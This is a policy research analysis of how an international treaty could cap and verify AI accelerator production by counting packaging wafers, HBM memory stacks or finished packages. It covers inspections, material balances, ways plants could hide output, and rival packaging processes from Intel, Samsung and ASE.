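At the higher yield, making B300s instead of H100s from the same wafers cuts the number of packages by 44%, doubles total memory and raises total computing power by 27%. At the lower yield, the switch reduces total computing power. Under a cap on the number of finished accelerators, the same switch would let total computing power rise 2.3-fold.

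Manufacturers would use a similar number of stacks for either chip, 14 million in the H100 packages and 12.8 million in the B300 packages, including stacks lost to failures. Stacks take up room on the interposer, so a limit on interposers also limits the number of stacks, though not how many gigabytes each stack holds.

### Computing power per unit

The table below applies the same method to seven accelerators. It uses the manufacturers' published ratings, with speed in trillions of dense 16-bit FLOP/s and memory in gigabytes. The figures per wafer do not subtract packaging losses.

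| Accelerator | Speed | HBM | Stacks | Packages per wafer | Speed per GB | Speed per stack | Speed per CoWoS wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 80 | 5 | 28 | 12.4 | 198 | 27,700 |
| H20 | 148 | 96 | 6 | 28 | 1.5 | 25 | 4,100 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 192 | 8 | 16 | 11.7 | 281 | 36,000 |
| B300 | 2,250 | 288 | 8 | 16 | 7.8 | 281 | 36,000 |
| MI300X | 1,307 | 192 | 8 | 16 | 6.8 | 163 | 20,900 |
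| TPU v7 | 2,307 | 192 | 8 | at least 16 | 12.0 | 288 | at least 36,900 |
| Rubin | 4,000 | 288 | 8 | 7 | 13.9 | 500 | 28,000 |

The figure for TPU packages per wafer is a lower bound because Epoch AI lists TPUs under CoWoS-S and a wafer fits at least 16 of the largest interposers TSMC recommends for that variant.

From the H100 to Rubin, speed per package quadrupled and speed per stack rose 2.5-fold. Speed per CoWoS wafer stayed almost the same, because each Rubin package takes up four times as much of the wafer. If nine Rubins fit on a wafer instead of seven, speed per wafer would be 36,000 trillion FLOP/s, the same as for Blackwell. Speed per logic wafer changed more, roughly doubling from about 64,000 trillion FLOP/s for H100s to about 130,000 trillion for Rubins, which have two dies of similar size on a newer process. These logic wafer figures assume 65 dies per wafer, before yield losses.

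Computing power per packaging wafer has been fairly steady since 2022, at least in 16-bit arithmetic. It has grown much faster in lower-precision formats, and any cap must allow for that. According to SemiAnalysis, NVIDIA gave the B300 more 4-bit throughput than the B200 on the same manufacturing process by removing higher-precision circuits, yet the table lists both chips at the same speed. The ratings are also theoretical peaks, and SemiAnalysis notes that power limits keep real workloads well below them.

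The H20 is an exception, because a gigabyte in an H20 stands for an eighth as much computing power as a gigabyte in an H100. NVIDIA made the H20 for the Chinese market by switching off much of the computing capacity of the Hopper die and adding a sixth working memory stack. It has 20% more memory than the H100 and 15% of its speed. If manufacturers put the 217 million GB from the example above into H20s, the total would be about 0.3 × 10²¹ FLOP/s instead of 2.7 × 10²¹.

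The H20 is strong evidence that memory does not determine computing power. It is weaker evidence against using memory as the unit for a cap, for two reasons. First, the H20 uses the same die and interposer size as the H100, so counting logic wafers or CoWoS wafers would misjudge it almost as badly. Only a rating of the finished accelerator would get it right. Second, the error is in the safe direction, because a company that uses its memory allowance on H20s ends up with far less computing power than the treaty permits. The greater risk to a cap is an accelerator with an H100's memory and several times its speed.

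### What designers would do under each unit

Companies already adjust their designs to whatever is scarce, and under a cap on stacks they would build taller ones. A B300 stack holds 36 GB in twelve layers and delivers about 1 terabyte per second, compared with 16 GB and 0.67 terabytes per second for an H100 stack. An H100 redesigned around three B300 stacks would have 108 GB, more than the original, and about 90% of the original's bandwidth (the rate at which data moves between memory and processor). The same number of stacks would serve 67% more accelerators. According to TrendForce, HBM2 stacks have four to eight DRAM dies and HBM4 stacks have up to sixteen, so the room to build taller stacks has grown with each generation.

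A cap on gigabytes gives companies a reason to use less memory per logic die. A company could make 50% more B200s than B300s under the same cap, and the two chips have the same 16-bit speed. It could go further by cutting memory that its customers find useful but can do without. For example, NVIDIA's H200 has 141 GB of memory, up from 80 GB in the H100, but the same rated computing speed, so a company could reverse that upgrade to stay under the cap.

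If the treaty counted DRAM wafers, memory makers would try to get more bits from each wafer. They can do this by making denser dies, wasting fewer of them or moving to a newer process. Each DRAM die holds 2 GB in the H100 and 3 GB in the B200. Such improvements happen even without a treaty, so the limit on wafers would have to fall to keep up with them.

Bandwidth is a less familiar unit, but it has some appeal because it reflects how quickly a chip can feed its arithmetic circuits. A designer could respond to a bandwidth cap with larger caches, small stores of fast memory on the logic die, so that the chip reads from HBM less often. Patel and colleagues describe how NVIDIA and AMD, without any treaty, gave their gaming cards large caches and kept much slower, cheaper memory. Some designs avoid HBM altogether, so a cap measured in any unit of HBM would not cover them. Inspectors would also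 have to make sure that nobody labels a stack with a low speed and runs it faster after delivery.

A limit on interposer area gives designers a reason to stack logic dies, which TSMC can do with a process called SoIC, because a second layer of logic takes up no extra interposer. Heat limits this for now. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap* points out that the lower die may overheat and the upper one may not get enough power, so many designs use the lower die for cache. SemiAnalysis doubts that one planned NVIDIA chip can exceed a watt per square millimetre even without stacking. Designers could also fit more logic on the same interposer by leaving out memory. The logic die covers less than half of the H100's estimated 1,750 mm² of interposer.

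TSMC's roadmap gives some idea of how much the computing power per packaging wafer or memory stack could change by the end of the decade. It compares a 2024 package with eight HBM3 stacks to one planned for 2029 with 24 stacks on an interposer of about 14 reticles. TSMC expects the later package to have 48 times as many computing transistors and 34 times the memory bandwidth. The growth figures below assume that the 2024 package covered 3.3 reticles.

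| Unit | Growth per package, 2024–2029 | Growth in transistors per unit |
|---|---|---|
| HBM stacks | 3-fold | 16-fold |
| Interposer area | about 4-fold | about 11-fold |
| Memory bandwidth | 34-fold | 1.4-fold |

Bandwidth comes out far ahead. Some of the growth comes from the choice of baseline, because TSMC compares against logic on a 7 nm-class process and the leading accelerators of 2024 already used newer ones. If the lower layer of logic holds cache, the number of computing transistors grows 24-fold and every figure in the last column halves. Even then, transistors per square millimetre of interposer would rise more than fivefold. Computing power per CoWoS wafer has been steady since 2022 because packages grew in area, and it will not stay steady through several years of stacking logic vertically.

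Rectangular panels may also replace wafers in packaging. Large square packages waste much of a round wafer, and TSMC is preparing a panel process called CoPoS. TrendForce's *Rapidus Scales Up Advanced Packaging, Targets 8-Reticle Interposers With 600mm Panels* (2026) cites a comparison by the Japanese manufacturer Rapidus, in which a 300 mm wafer fits four interposers of eight reticles each and a 600 mm square panel fits 49. The panel has about five times the wafer's area but holds about twelve times as many interposers. TrendForce also cites industry estimates that panels of this size raise the usable share of the area from 57% to 87%. A treaty that counted each panel as one wafer would understate capacity by a factor of about twelve, and one that converted panels to wafers by total area would still understate it by a factor of more than two. Counting interposer area avoids both errors.

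### How often the table would need revising

A table that converts CoWoS wafers or gigabytes of memory into computing power would need revision at least once a year, and sooner when a new package enters production. TSMC says it has shortened the development of each CoWoS generation from about two years to one. Its roadmap increases package size from 5.5 reticles in 2026 to 9.5 in 2027 and 14 in 2028. NVIDIA also changes memory between chip generations, as it did with the H200 and B300, so a table in gigabytes would need more revisions than one in CoWoS wafers.

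Yields change faster than designs. According to Epoch AI, CoWoS-L yields improved through 2025, and each improvement allows more accelerators to be made under a cap on wafers started. TSMC now reports yields of 98–99%, so existing packages have little room to improve. A new package could start with a lower yield, so the treaty would need either a quarterly yield figure from the plant or a rule that counts only working output.

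Forecasts are a poor basis for the entries. In April 2024 TrendForce expected the B200 to get twelve-layer stacks and 288 GB the following year, in a release reprinted as I-Connect007's *Demand for NVIDIA’s Blackwell Platform Expected to Boost TSMC’s CoWoS Total Capacity*. TechInsights (2025) took apart a B200 and found eight stacks of eight memory dies, the 192 GB version. The B300 got the 288 GB. More recently, TrendForce relayed a report that NVIDIA had decided against a four-die package for Rubin Ultra. That package would have covered 7.5 to 8 reticles and greatly reduced yield. An entry based on the four-die plan would have been wrong even before the product shipped, because the design had changed.

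It would be safer to add an entry when a company submits a finished design for production, and to forbid packaging anything without an entry. New packages take long enough to reach production to allow this. TrendForce (2024) expected Blackwell to reach significant volume only at the end of 2024 or in early 2025, partly because CoWoS-L needed lengthy validation and testing. TSMC now plans to circulate the technical conditions for new packages six quarters before production. The treaty body would therefore know a package's size well before it had to count any, although companies might object to disclosing the logic design that determines the package's speed.

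### Running models and training them

Memory is a better measure of a chip's capacity to run a model than to train one. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read all the weights, the numbers that make up the model, from memory. It does about two operations with each weight. A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes, so serving one user needs roughly one operation per byte read. The H100 can do about 295 operations in the time it takes to read a byte, so its arithmetic circuits would be mostly idle.

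A model with 30 billion weights takes up 60 GB. NVIDIA rates the H100's memory at 3.35 terabytes per second and the H20's at 4. For a single user, the H100 can therefore produce at most about 56 tokens per second and the H20 about 67, even though the H20 has only 15% of the H100's computing speed. Serving many users together changes this, because the chip can read each weight once and use it for all of them. Above about 44 simultaneous users, the H100 is faster because the H20 is limited by its computing speed. With enough users, the H100 is nearly seven times as fast. The calculation leaves out the stored text of each conversation, which the chip must also read from memory and which favours the H20 somewhat.

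Training resembles the case with many users. The chips process thousands of tokens together, so they do a lot of arithmetic each time they read the weights, and speed depends mainly on FLOP/s. An H20 would therefore be a poor substitute for an H100 in a large training run, despite its better memory. Training also has to store intermediate results and several extra numbers for every weight, but a developer can spread these over more chips. Patel and colleagues go further and describe memory as a bottleneck for training as well as for running models. They are right that too little bandwidth leaves some of a chip's computing power unused in both. Reinforcement learning falls between ordinary training and running models, because the model has to write many answers before the developer updates its weights.

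The choice of unit therefore depends partly on what the treaty is meant to prevent. If the concern is a very large training run, a gigabyte limit must be set for the most compute-heavy design anyone could build, which makes it strict enough to hurt makers of ordinary accelerators. If the concern is how many copies of a capable model can run at once, memory capacity in gigabytes limits how many copies fit, and bandwidth limits how fast they can work when each serves only a few users.

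## Measurement: how accurately packaging and memory output can be counted

Analysts already estimate the industry's packaging and memory output from outside the factories, but a cap would probably require inspectors inside them. The outside estimates still matter because they show how much anyone could check without a plant's cooperation, and because negotiators would have little other evidence when they set the first limit.

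### Estimating output from outside

Each quarter, TSMC reports the share of its wafer revenue from each manufacturing process. To estimate the supply of logic wafers, Epoch AI converts that share into dollars and divides by a price per wafer. In the last quarter of 2025, TSMC earned $8.01 billion from 3 nm wafers. At $20,000 each, that is about 400,000 wafers. Epoch AI then assumes that TSMC has 90% of the world's capacity on these processes, which brings the global total to 445,000.

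The revenue figure is reliable. TSMC rounds the shares to whole percentages, but for a share of 28% the rounding error is less than 2%. The wafer price is less certain because it can vary with the customer and the contract. Epoch AI's range for 3 nm is $17,000 to $22,000 per wafer, so the same revenue could represent 364,000 to 471,000 wafers.

TSMC publishes no comparable figure for CoWoS. Epoch AI takes analysts' estimates of monthly capacity at the end of each year, many of them from the industry site SemiWiki, assumes capacity changes at a steady rate between those dates, and adds up the months. That assumption is a significant source of error when capacity doubles in a year, because a large plant that opened in February would make far more wafers that year than one that opened in November, yet the year-end figures would be the same. The method also measures capacity, which may exceed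 actual output.

Epoch AI measures the HBM market in dollars. Micron has estimated the whole market at about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025, and Goldman Sachs has a similar figure for 2025. For single quarters, Epoch AI divides one supplier's HBM revenue by Counterpoint Research's estimate of that supplier's market share. That revenue is itself partly estimated. SK Hynix said that HBM made up roughly 30% of its DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2024 and 40% in the fourth, and Epoch AI applies those percentages to the company's total DRAM revenue. Epoch AI has more confidence in the annual figures than in the quarterly ones.

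Dollar sales are an awkward measure for a cap on stacks or gigabytes, because a rise in price looks the same as a rise in output. For one older type of HBM, Epoch AI uses a price of $12 to $15 per gigabyte. If all the HBM in the $35 billion 2025 market had sold at those prices, the total would have been between 2.3 and 2.9 billion gigabytes, a range wide enough to cover the memory in two million B300s.

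Total logic output is therefore better documented in public than total packaging or memory output. But a cap on AI chips requires knowing AI's share, which is hard to find for logic. AI uses most CoWoS output, so a good estimate of the total would also be close to AI's use. For logic, analysts have to calculate wafer use from the number of accelerators sold, and the result depends on die yields that outsiders can only estimate. Epoch AI estimates the B200's yield at 40–70%, and the same number of chips would have taken 75% more wafers at 40% than at 70%.

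Inventories add to the error. NVIDIA had $3.8 billion of raw materials on its books in January 2026. Epoch AI assumes that 70–80% of this was for GPUs, and that HBM made up 30–70% of the GPU part. The HBM in inventory could therefore have cost anywhere from $0.8 billion to $2.1 billion, a gap equal to about 12% of world HBM sales in the last quarter of 2025. Someone with access to the warehouses could count the stacks instead of estimating.

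### How closely the estimates agree

Epoch AI compares its results with those of banks and research firms. These are the main comparisons for wafers:

| | Epoch AI | Other estimate | Epoch AI's difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA, CoWoS wafers, 2024 | 187,000 | 192,000 (JP Morgan) | −3% |
| AMD, CoWoS wafers, 2024 | 49,000 | 45,000 (JP Morgan) | +9% |
| AMD, CoWoS wafers, 2025 | 55,000 | 52,000 (JP Morgan) | +6% |
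| Google, CoWoS wafers, 2024 | 51,000 | 70,000 (JP Morgan, for Broadcom) | −27% |
| Google, CoWoS wafers, 2025 | 81,000 | 96,000 (JP Morgan, for Broadcom) | −16% |
| TSMC, 3 nm wafers, 2025 | 1.28 million | 1.19 million (SemiAnalysis) | +8% |

The figures for NVIDIA are close, which is encouraging because NVIDIA uses more CoWoS than everyone else combined. The largest gaps are for Google, and differing definitions may explain part of them. JP Morgan counts wafers for Broadcom, which helps Google develop its TPUs and may also have used some of those wafers for other customers, such as Meta. Another firm, Global Semi Research, puts Google's 2025 use at 80,000 wafers, almost the same as Epoch AI's estimate. A treaty that gave each company a quota would have to specify whether a wafer counts against the quota of the company that orders it or the one that will use the chips.

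Epoch AI's 3 nm estimates are 4% to 13% above SemiAnalysis's in every quarter of 2025. Errors that all go in the same direction suggest a wrong assumption. Epoch AI suspects its fixed price of $20,000 per wafer, because dividing by that price would give too many wafers if the average price were higher.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because analysts may well rely on the same suppliers and trade reports. SemiWiki, for example, provides some of the capacity figures in Epoch AI's model and also the market shares that Epoch AI uses to check its results for AMD and Google. Export controls provided a better test. In April 2025, new US restrictions left NVIDIA with H20 chips that it could not sell, and it wrote down $1.9 billion of inventory. Epoch AI divided that sum by its own estimate of what an H20 costs to make and got 600,000 to 700,000 chips, which matched separate reports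 of the number left unsold. This supports the cost model for one chip but does not test the capacity figures for CoWoS.

Those capacity figures leave a wide margin of uncertainty for 2026. Epoch AI's range was 65,000–75,000 wafers a month at the start of the year and 90,000–110,000 at the end. Averaging the start and end figures gives 930,000 wafers for the year at the low end and 1.11 million at the high end. The difference of 180,000 wafers is enough for about 2.9 million packages of the B300's size, or 1.26 million Rubins at seven to a wafer. That many Rubins equal about five million H100s in 16-bit computing power. The later reports of 130,000 wafers a month by December imply about 1.2 million for the year, more than Epoch AI's high figures give.

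Estimates this rough could show that a country had doubled its output or that a declared baseline was badly wrong, but they are not precise enough to enforce a limit to within 10%. They also depend on companies selling their chips and reporting the revenue honestly. A government programme that made accelerators for its own use might produce no sales figures.

Outside counts of finished accelerators have gaps too. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.1 million to China. The rest, almost 3.4 million, belonged to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners.

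### What inspectors could count inside a plant

An inspector in a packaging plant would have much better records. Chip factories move wafers in numbered batches, called lots, and their machines log what they do to each lot. For a wafer of H100s, the lot record would show when the plant started the interposers. The bonding log would show the machine placing a logic die and its memory stacks at each of 28 positions. The test log would list which of the 28 packages worked. After that, each package should appear either under a serial number in the shipping records or on the scrap list. If the bonding log has 28 packages and the later records only 27, the plant has to account for the missing one.

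In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart propose two ways to make such records useful to a treaty body. Firms along the supply chain would keep a chain of custody, documenting every transfer and period of storage. Inspectors would visit the plants, install cameras, interview staff and audit the inventory to confirm that each plant has the capacity it claims and makes nothing unauthorised. Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of inspections as high and think they could be ready in less than a year. That rating assumes that governments badly want an agreement. It was made for chip fabs, but nothing in the method is specific to them.

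Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, six include tracking of chip production and only three include inspections of fabs.

Packaging is easier to count than logic fab output mainly because an inspector has far less non-AI output to sort through. The number of sites is a smaller advantage. There are fewer than 20 logic fabs, which is already a manageable number, while HBM comes from three companies and packaging is spreading from TSMC to contractors.

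Inspectors can check a random sample of units instead of every one. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest following random samples of AI chips from manufacture to destruction, using cameras and hard-to-copy identifiers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that random audits would probably be enough, because a data centre for frontier training needs so many chips. If 1% of the chips on a register are missing from their declared locations, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. That chance is nearly the same whether the register lists a hundred thousand chips or ten million.

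However, sampling from a register can detect registered chips that have gone missing, but not accelerators that the plant built and did not register.

Serial numbers are also easier to fake than they look. In 2026 US prosecutors indicted three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro on charges of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) uses the case to show how people can stage an on-site inspection, and recommends that inspectors test whether the equipment works and check the labels for tampering. A number inside the chip is better than one on a label. The H100 contains a private cryptographic key that could prove its identity, though Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips could protect such a key from a capable state.

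### A material balance for memory stacks

To find accelerators that a plant never registered, inspectors can look at what the plant took in. A material balance is a check that what enters a plant equals what leaves it plus stock and recorded scrap. Suppose a plant makes one million working accelerators in a year, each with eight HBM stacks, and 97% of the packages it starts come out working. It has to start 1,030,900 packages, which use about 8.25 million stacks. The stocks and deliveries in this example are invented:

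| HBM stacks over one year | |
|---|---|
| In stock at the start | 500,000 |
| Received from memory makers | 8,300,000 |
| Shipped in working accelerators | −8,000,000 |
| Lost in failed packages | −247,400 |
| In stock at the end | −470,000 |
| Unexplained | 82,600 |

The unexplained stacks are 1% of what the plant used. They would equip about 10,300 packages, of which about 10,000 would work. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centres down to about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100s. A 1% loss at one plant would therefore be enough to supply a cluster of about the size that satellites might start to miss. The same percentage loss across the whole industry would be far more serious. If NVIDIA makes the 7.4 million GPUs that UBS forecast for 2026, and each has eight stacks, 1% of the stacks would equip about 76,000 packages.

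Nuclear inspectors have done this kind of accounting for decades. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how states declare the amount and location of all their nuclear material, and how inspectors check these declarations with measurements, surveillance and checks on the layout of each plant. HBM should be easier to account for in one respect, because stacks are separate objects that inspectors can count exactly. Nuclear material is often a powder or liquid that inspectors have to weigh and sample, and every measurement has some error. A 1% discrepancy in HBM stacks would point to bad records or theft rather than measurement error.

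The balance becomes harder to cheat when inspectors repeat it for other parts. A hidden B300 needs two logic dies, eight HBM stacks and a substrate. Separate companies make these, so all of their shipping records would have to be wrong by matching amounts. At the memory makers, inspectors could count base dies, because each HBM stack has exactly one and ordinary memory has none. This would also help them tell HBM from ordinary DRAM, which starts out in the same fabs.

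### False scrap

A plant can also cheat without upsetting the balance by understating its yield. Suppose the plant in the example has a yield of 98% but reports 97%. It starts 1,030,900 packages, and 1,010,300 of them work. It ships a million, keeps the other 10,300 working accelerators and records them among about 31,000 failures, so every memory stack is still accounted for. Understating yield by one percentage point gains the plant about as much as stealing 1% of the memory, and it gets complete accelerators instead of parts.

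Inspectors would therefore have to count the failed packages themselves and watch the plant destroy them. The plant might fill the gap with dummies made of dead dies and blank silicon, but a third of the scrap would then be fake. If inspectors could tell a dummy from a genuine failure, a random sample of ten would have a 98% chance of exposing the fraud.

A plant can hide output more easily when a product is new, because yields are lower and nobody outside knows what to expect. A plant that reported a yield of 65% when the true yield was 70% could hide 77,000 accelerators for every million it declared. Hiding output is much harder on mature lines. TSMC has publicly claimed yields of 98–99%, so it would struggle to convince an inspector that such a line was losing one package in ten.

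Logic fabs can hide more output because more of their dies fail. If a fab declared a yield of 75% when the true yield was 80%, it could hide about 69,000 dies for every million H100s. Those dies would still need packaging and memory, so a material balance at the packaging plant could still reveal them. This is a good reason to put the main count late in production, when less scrap is produced between the count and the finished accelerator.

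A false scrap scheme also needs the cooperation of test engineers and warehouse staff, who would see working packages on the failure list. Baker and colleagues argue that whistleblower programmes and interviews make this kind of collusion risky. One of their interviewees, who had worked in hardware manufacturing, said that many people in a company would normally know about even a change to an existing chip design, because the software requires approvals and several layers of staff have to sign off. This is a single account, and it concerns design changes, not hidden output. A state that selected and watched the staff could limit the secret to far fewer people.

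### Watching the gate

Arms control has a direct precedent for monitoring a factory's output. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a class of American and Soviet missiles. American inspectors watched the gate of a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors watched a plant at Magna, Utah. INF inspections ended in 2001, but the Americans stayed at Votkinsk until 2009 under START, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. Votkinsk still made a permitted missile with a stage much like one on a banned missile, so the Americans had to check what was leaving as well as how much. Scher and Thiergart cite START as a precedent for the same kind of monitoring at the gates of data centres.

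Missiles are much easier to detect leaving a plant than memory is. At Votkinsk, inspectors could ignore any vehicle too small to hold a missile stage. An HBM stack is about 11 mm square and less than a millimetre thick, so the 82,600 missing stacks in the example would take up less than ten litres unpacked. Someone could carry them out in a rucksack, or people could take out a few at a time over a year. A plant could search every person and parcel, as some industries do with gold and diamonds, but this would be a heavier burden than the INF Treaty imposed. Gate checks at a chip plant are therefore more useful for matching declared shipments to their paperwork than for stopping theft, which inspectors would have to detect mainly through the material balance.

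Other inspections came closer to counting small numbers of specific items. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) cites an arms treaty as a precedent for inspecting data centres. Under that treaty, inspectors made a limited number of tightly structured visits and counted the warhead-carrying re-entry vehicles on deployed missiles. The same format would suit a packaging plant, where inspectors would have a short list of things to count and little freedom to look at anything else.

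The nuclear record is encouraging when inspectors can go beyond declared sites. According to Baker, the strongest widely used system for each type of nuclear treaty has had no known major failure. An earlier system focused on declared plants and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and Iraq came close to building a weapon despite inspections. A balance at TSMC's declared packaging plants would have the same weakness because it would not cover a secret packaging line elsewhere.

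Counting HBM at the memory makers would close much of that gap. A secret line that uses HBM needs a supply of stacks, and if every maker's shipments have to match the receipts of a declared plant, any stacks diverted to the secret line will show up as missing. Baker and colleagues suggest that data centre inspections borrow another practice of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks a building's design and visits it during construction. This would also work for detecting hidden rooms inside declared packaging plants.

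### Trade secrets

Companies would object to much of this. Baker lists the protection of commercial secrets among the pressures that shaped nuclear inspections. In chip packaging, the figures inspectors most need are among the most sensitive. Yields affect prices, and the number of packages started for each customer would show how well NVIDIA's next product was selling months before NVIDIA told its investors.

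Inspectors could work under restrictions. Baker and colleagues note that host-country staff accompany nuclear inspectors at all times, and they suggest that a verification office could hire citizens of third countries to conduct interviews. They also discuss limiting what auditors may take away, at the strictest to a statement of whether the party has complied. For packaging, an auditor might view scrap records on the plant's computers and report only whether the balance closed.

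That protects the company but makes falsely reported scrap harder to find, because suspicious yields are easiest to spot by comparing plants and quarters. Letting the same auditors visit several plants would help, though competitors might trust them less. Counting packages is still less intrusive than checking the designs on logic wafers, which could expose how a chip works. A treaty that converts package counts into computing power would need each chip's speed but not its circuit layout.

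Financial records provide a check that reveals less about technology. Baker and colleagues suggest audits to see whether an organisation's cash flows add up. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) compares verification to a tax audit, in which officials examine past records for signs of evasion. Auditors could compare a packaging plant's payments for substrates with its declared output. However, invoices can be forged, and a plant that receives its memory from the customer may never pay for the stacks.

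### Double counting between stages

A memory stack can enter the records several times, such as when the memory maker ships it, when the packaging plant receives it and when the finished accelerator leaves. If each country reported its own output and an agency added up the reports, a stack made in Korea and packaged in Taiwan would count twice. Packages can also be counted twice if TSMC bonds the dies to the interposer and a contractor mounts the result on a substrate. A treaty can avoid this by counting only one event towards the cap, such as a package passing its final test, and using the other records as checks.

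Stock in transit needs its own line in the accounts. Suppose stacks take two weeks to get from the memory maker into the packaging plant's records. At 8.3 million stacks a year, about 320,000 would be in transit at any time, almost four times the number missing in the example. A thief could pass off the loss as a late delivery for months unless inspectors matched individual shipments at both ends.

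The rules must also specify how to count failed packages. If the cap counts packages when they enter the line, as Epoch AI does in its estimates of CoWoS use, failed packages use up some of the allowance, and a plant gains nothing by reporting working packages as scrap. If the cap counts only packages that pass the final test, a plant could evade it with such false reports. But under counting at the start, a plant with a difficult new product would use much of its allowance on packages that never work. Packages sent back for repair would also have to keep their original number so that they are not counted twice.

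## Packaging alternatives: what could be built outside a CoWoS cap

CoWoS is a TSMC trade name, so a cap defined by that name would miss rival processes from Intel, Samsung and several packaging contractors, as well as similar processes that TSMC sells under other names.

### How the CoWoS variants differ

In CoWoS-S, a single piece of silicon, the interposer, carries all the wiring between the dies. To make an interposer larger than one reticle, TSMC joins several exposures edge to edge. *CoWoS Architecture Evolution for Next Generation HPC on 2.5D System in Package*, a paper by Hu, Liang and other TSMC engineers, describes silicon interposers of up to 2,500 mm² made with four masks. Even larger interposers are slower to produce, and fewer fit on each wafer, so each defective one costs more.

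CoWoS-L uses silicon only where the wiring has to be densest. TSMC makes small silicon bridges, tests them, and places the good ones on a carrier wafer among copper posts. It fills the gaps with moulding compound, polishes the surface and adds a layer of wiring on each side. A test version measured 43 by 58 mm and had more than ten bridges under three logic dies and eight HBM stacks.

CoWoS-R connects dies with copper traces in polymer, without the bridges used in CoWoS-L. According to TSMC, the traces are at least 2 micrometres wide. The finest wires on the CoWoS-L bridges are 0.8 micrometres wide, so more of them fit between two dies.

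These differences affect how a treaty should be worded. Tom's Hardware reports that every Blackwell and Rubin GPU requires CoWoS-L, so a cap on packages with "a silicon interposer" could miss NVIDIA's main products. A cap that named CoWoS would cover them but miss InFO, a separate family of TSMC packages. A conference presentation by TSMC (2021) shows versions of InFO with the same two kinds of wiring as CoWoS-R and CoWoS-L. The main difference is that TSMC builds the wiring onto the chips in InFO, while in CoWoS it makes the wiring first.

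### Intel's EMIB

Intel's Embedded Multi-die Interconnect Bridge (EMIB) connects dies without an interposer. Small silicon bridges set into the package substrate carry the dense connections between dies, and ordinary substrate wiring carries the others. Intel also sells three processes called Foveros-S, R and B, which closely match the three CoWoS variants, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Intel's EMIB and Foveros advanced packaging roadmaps*.

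EMIB-T, the version of EMIB meant for large AI chips, adds copper connections running vertically through each bridge. In older EMIB, power must travel around the bridges to reach the parts of the dies above them. Ahmad, DC and colleagues (2026), in *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges*, report Intel's claim that the vertical path reduces the voltage drop by 68–80%. They consider EMIB-T the most credible alternative to CoWoS for large accelerators, though still behind it in several respects.

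In early December 2026, Intel said that it had begun initial production of EMIB-T packages holding nine reticles of silicon, and that HBM from three makers had passed its qualification tests. UDN's *砸27億美元擴產！英特爾三大HBM廠完成認證* reports that Intel expects volume to rise quickly in 2027 and will spend $2.7 billion over two years on equipment for a plant in Penang, Malaysia. Each package is about 120 mm square and contains more than 20 bridges, according to UDN's *英特爾9倍光罩封裝啟動首批生產*. TSMC was still developing its nine-reticle CoWoS in October. Intel was promoting its process at a press event, where it said yields were improving faster than planned but gave no figure.

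Google is the largest reported customer for Intel's EMIB packaging. *Intel's EMIB packaging gains traction* (Shilov, 2026) relays a report that Google chose EMIB-T over CoWoS-L for its next TPU, and Tom's Hardware reported an order for more than three million TPUs in 2028. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer*, Microsoft has publicly committed to EMIB for its own data centre chips but has not said which chips or how many. Intel also names Amazon and Cisco as customers.

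If Google's order is real, the leakage from a CoWoS cap would be large. Even if they were no faster than today's TPU v7, three million TPUs would provide about 6.9 × 10²¹ dense 16-bit FLOP/s, none of which would count towards the cap. That is twice as much as the B300s made from 100,000 CoWoS wafers would provide at a 95% yield.

Adding EMIB to the list of capped processes would not be enough, because EMIB has no interposer wafers to count. Counting wafers of bridges would be misleading, because one wafer can supply many packages. About 1,200 bridges the size of one Intel test bridge (3 by 18 mm) fit on a wafer, enough for 60 packages with 20 bridges each, whereas a wafer holds only four interposers of eight reticles. Inspectors would do better to count finished packages and use the bridges as a check. World Journal's *英特爾先進封裝報捷 完成首家客戶的設計定案* reports that Intel makes the bridges in New Mexico,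 so inspectors could compare output there with the number of packages declared in Penang.

### Samsung and the packaging contractors

*Advanced Packaging Part 2* (Patel, 2022) lists more than a dozen brand names for advanced packaging processes, including I-Cube, Samsung's rival to CoWoS. Ahmad and colleagues report that Samsung has proposed a silicon interposer with eight layers of wiring for HBM4E, a coming generation of memory. At least one AI chip designer, Baidu, has used Samsung instead of TSMC for its accelerators.

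Samsung would be harder to inspect than TSMC because it makes logic dies, HBM and packages. If Samsung made an entire accelerator, it would hold all the records that a material balance compares, and inspectors would need access to its memory and logic fabs as well as its packaging lines.

The Taiwanese contractor ASE offers a process called FOCoS, which connects processors and memory through up to twelve layers of copper wiring. A second version adds silicon bridges, as does FOEB, a process from ASE's subsidiary SPIL, according to TrendForce's *Advanced Packaging* (2026). Patel and colleagues noted in 2023 that ASE and the American contractor Amkor have to buy silicon interposers and bridges from a foundry such as UMC. Inspectors could also check records of those purchases, but there would be none for FOCoS without bridges.

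Wang (2026) reports in *ASE lifts 2026 capex to record US$10.5 billion* that ASE had raised its 2026 investment budget twice by July. The company has since raised it again, to $11.5 billion, according to *ASX's LEAP Demand Accelerates*, an investor commentary by Mukherjee that relays the company's projections. ASE expects more than $4 billion of revenue from advanced packaging and testing in 2026 and twice as much in 2027. It expects only $300 million of the 2026 total to come from packages on which it performs the full process, rising to more than $1 billion in 2027.

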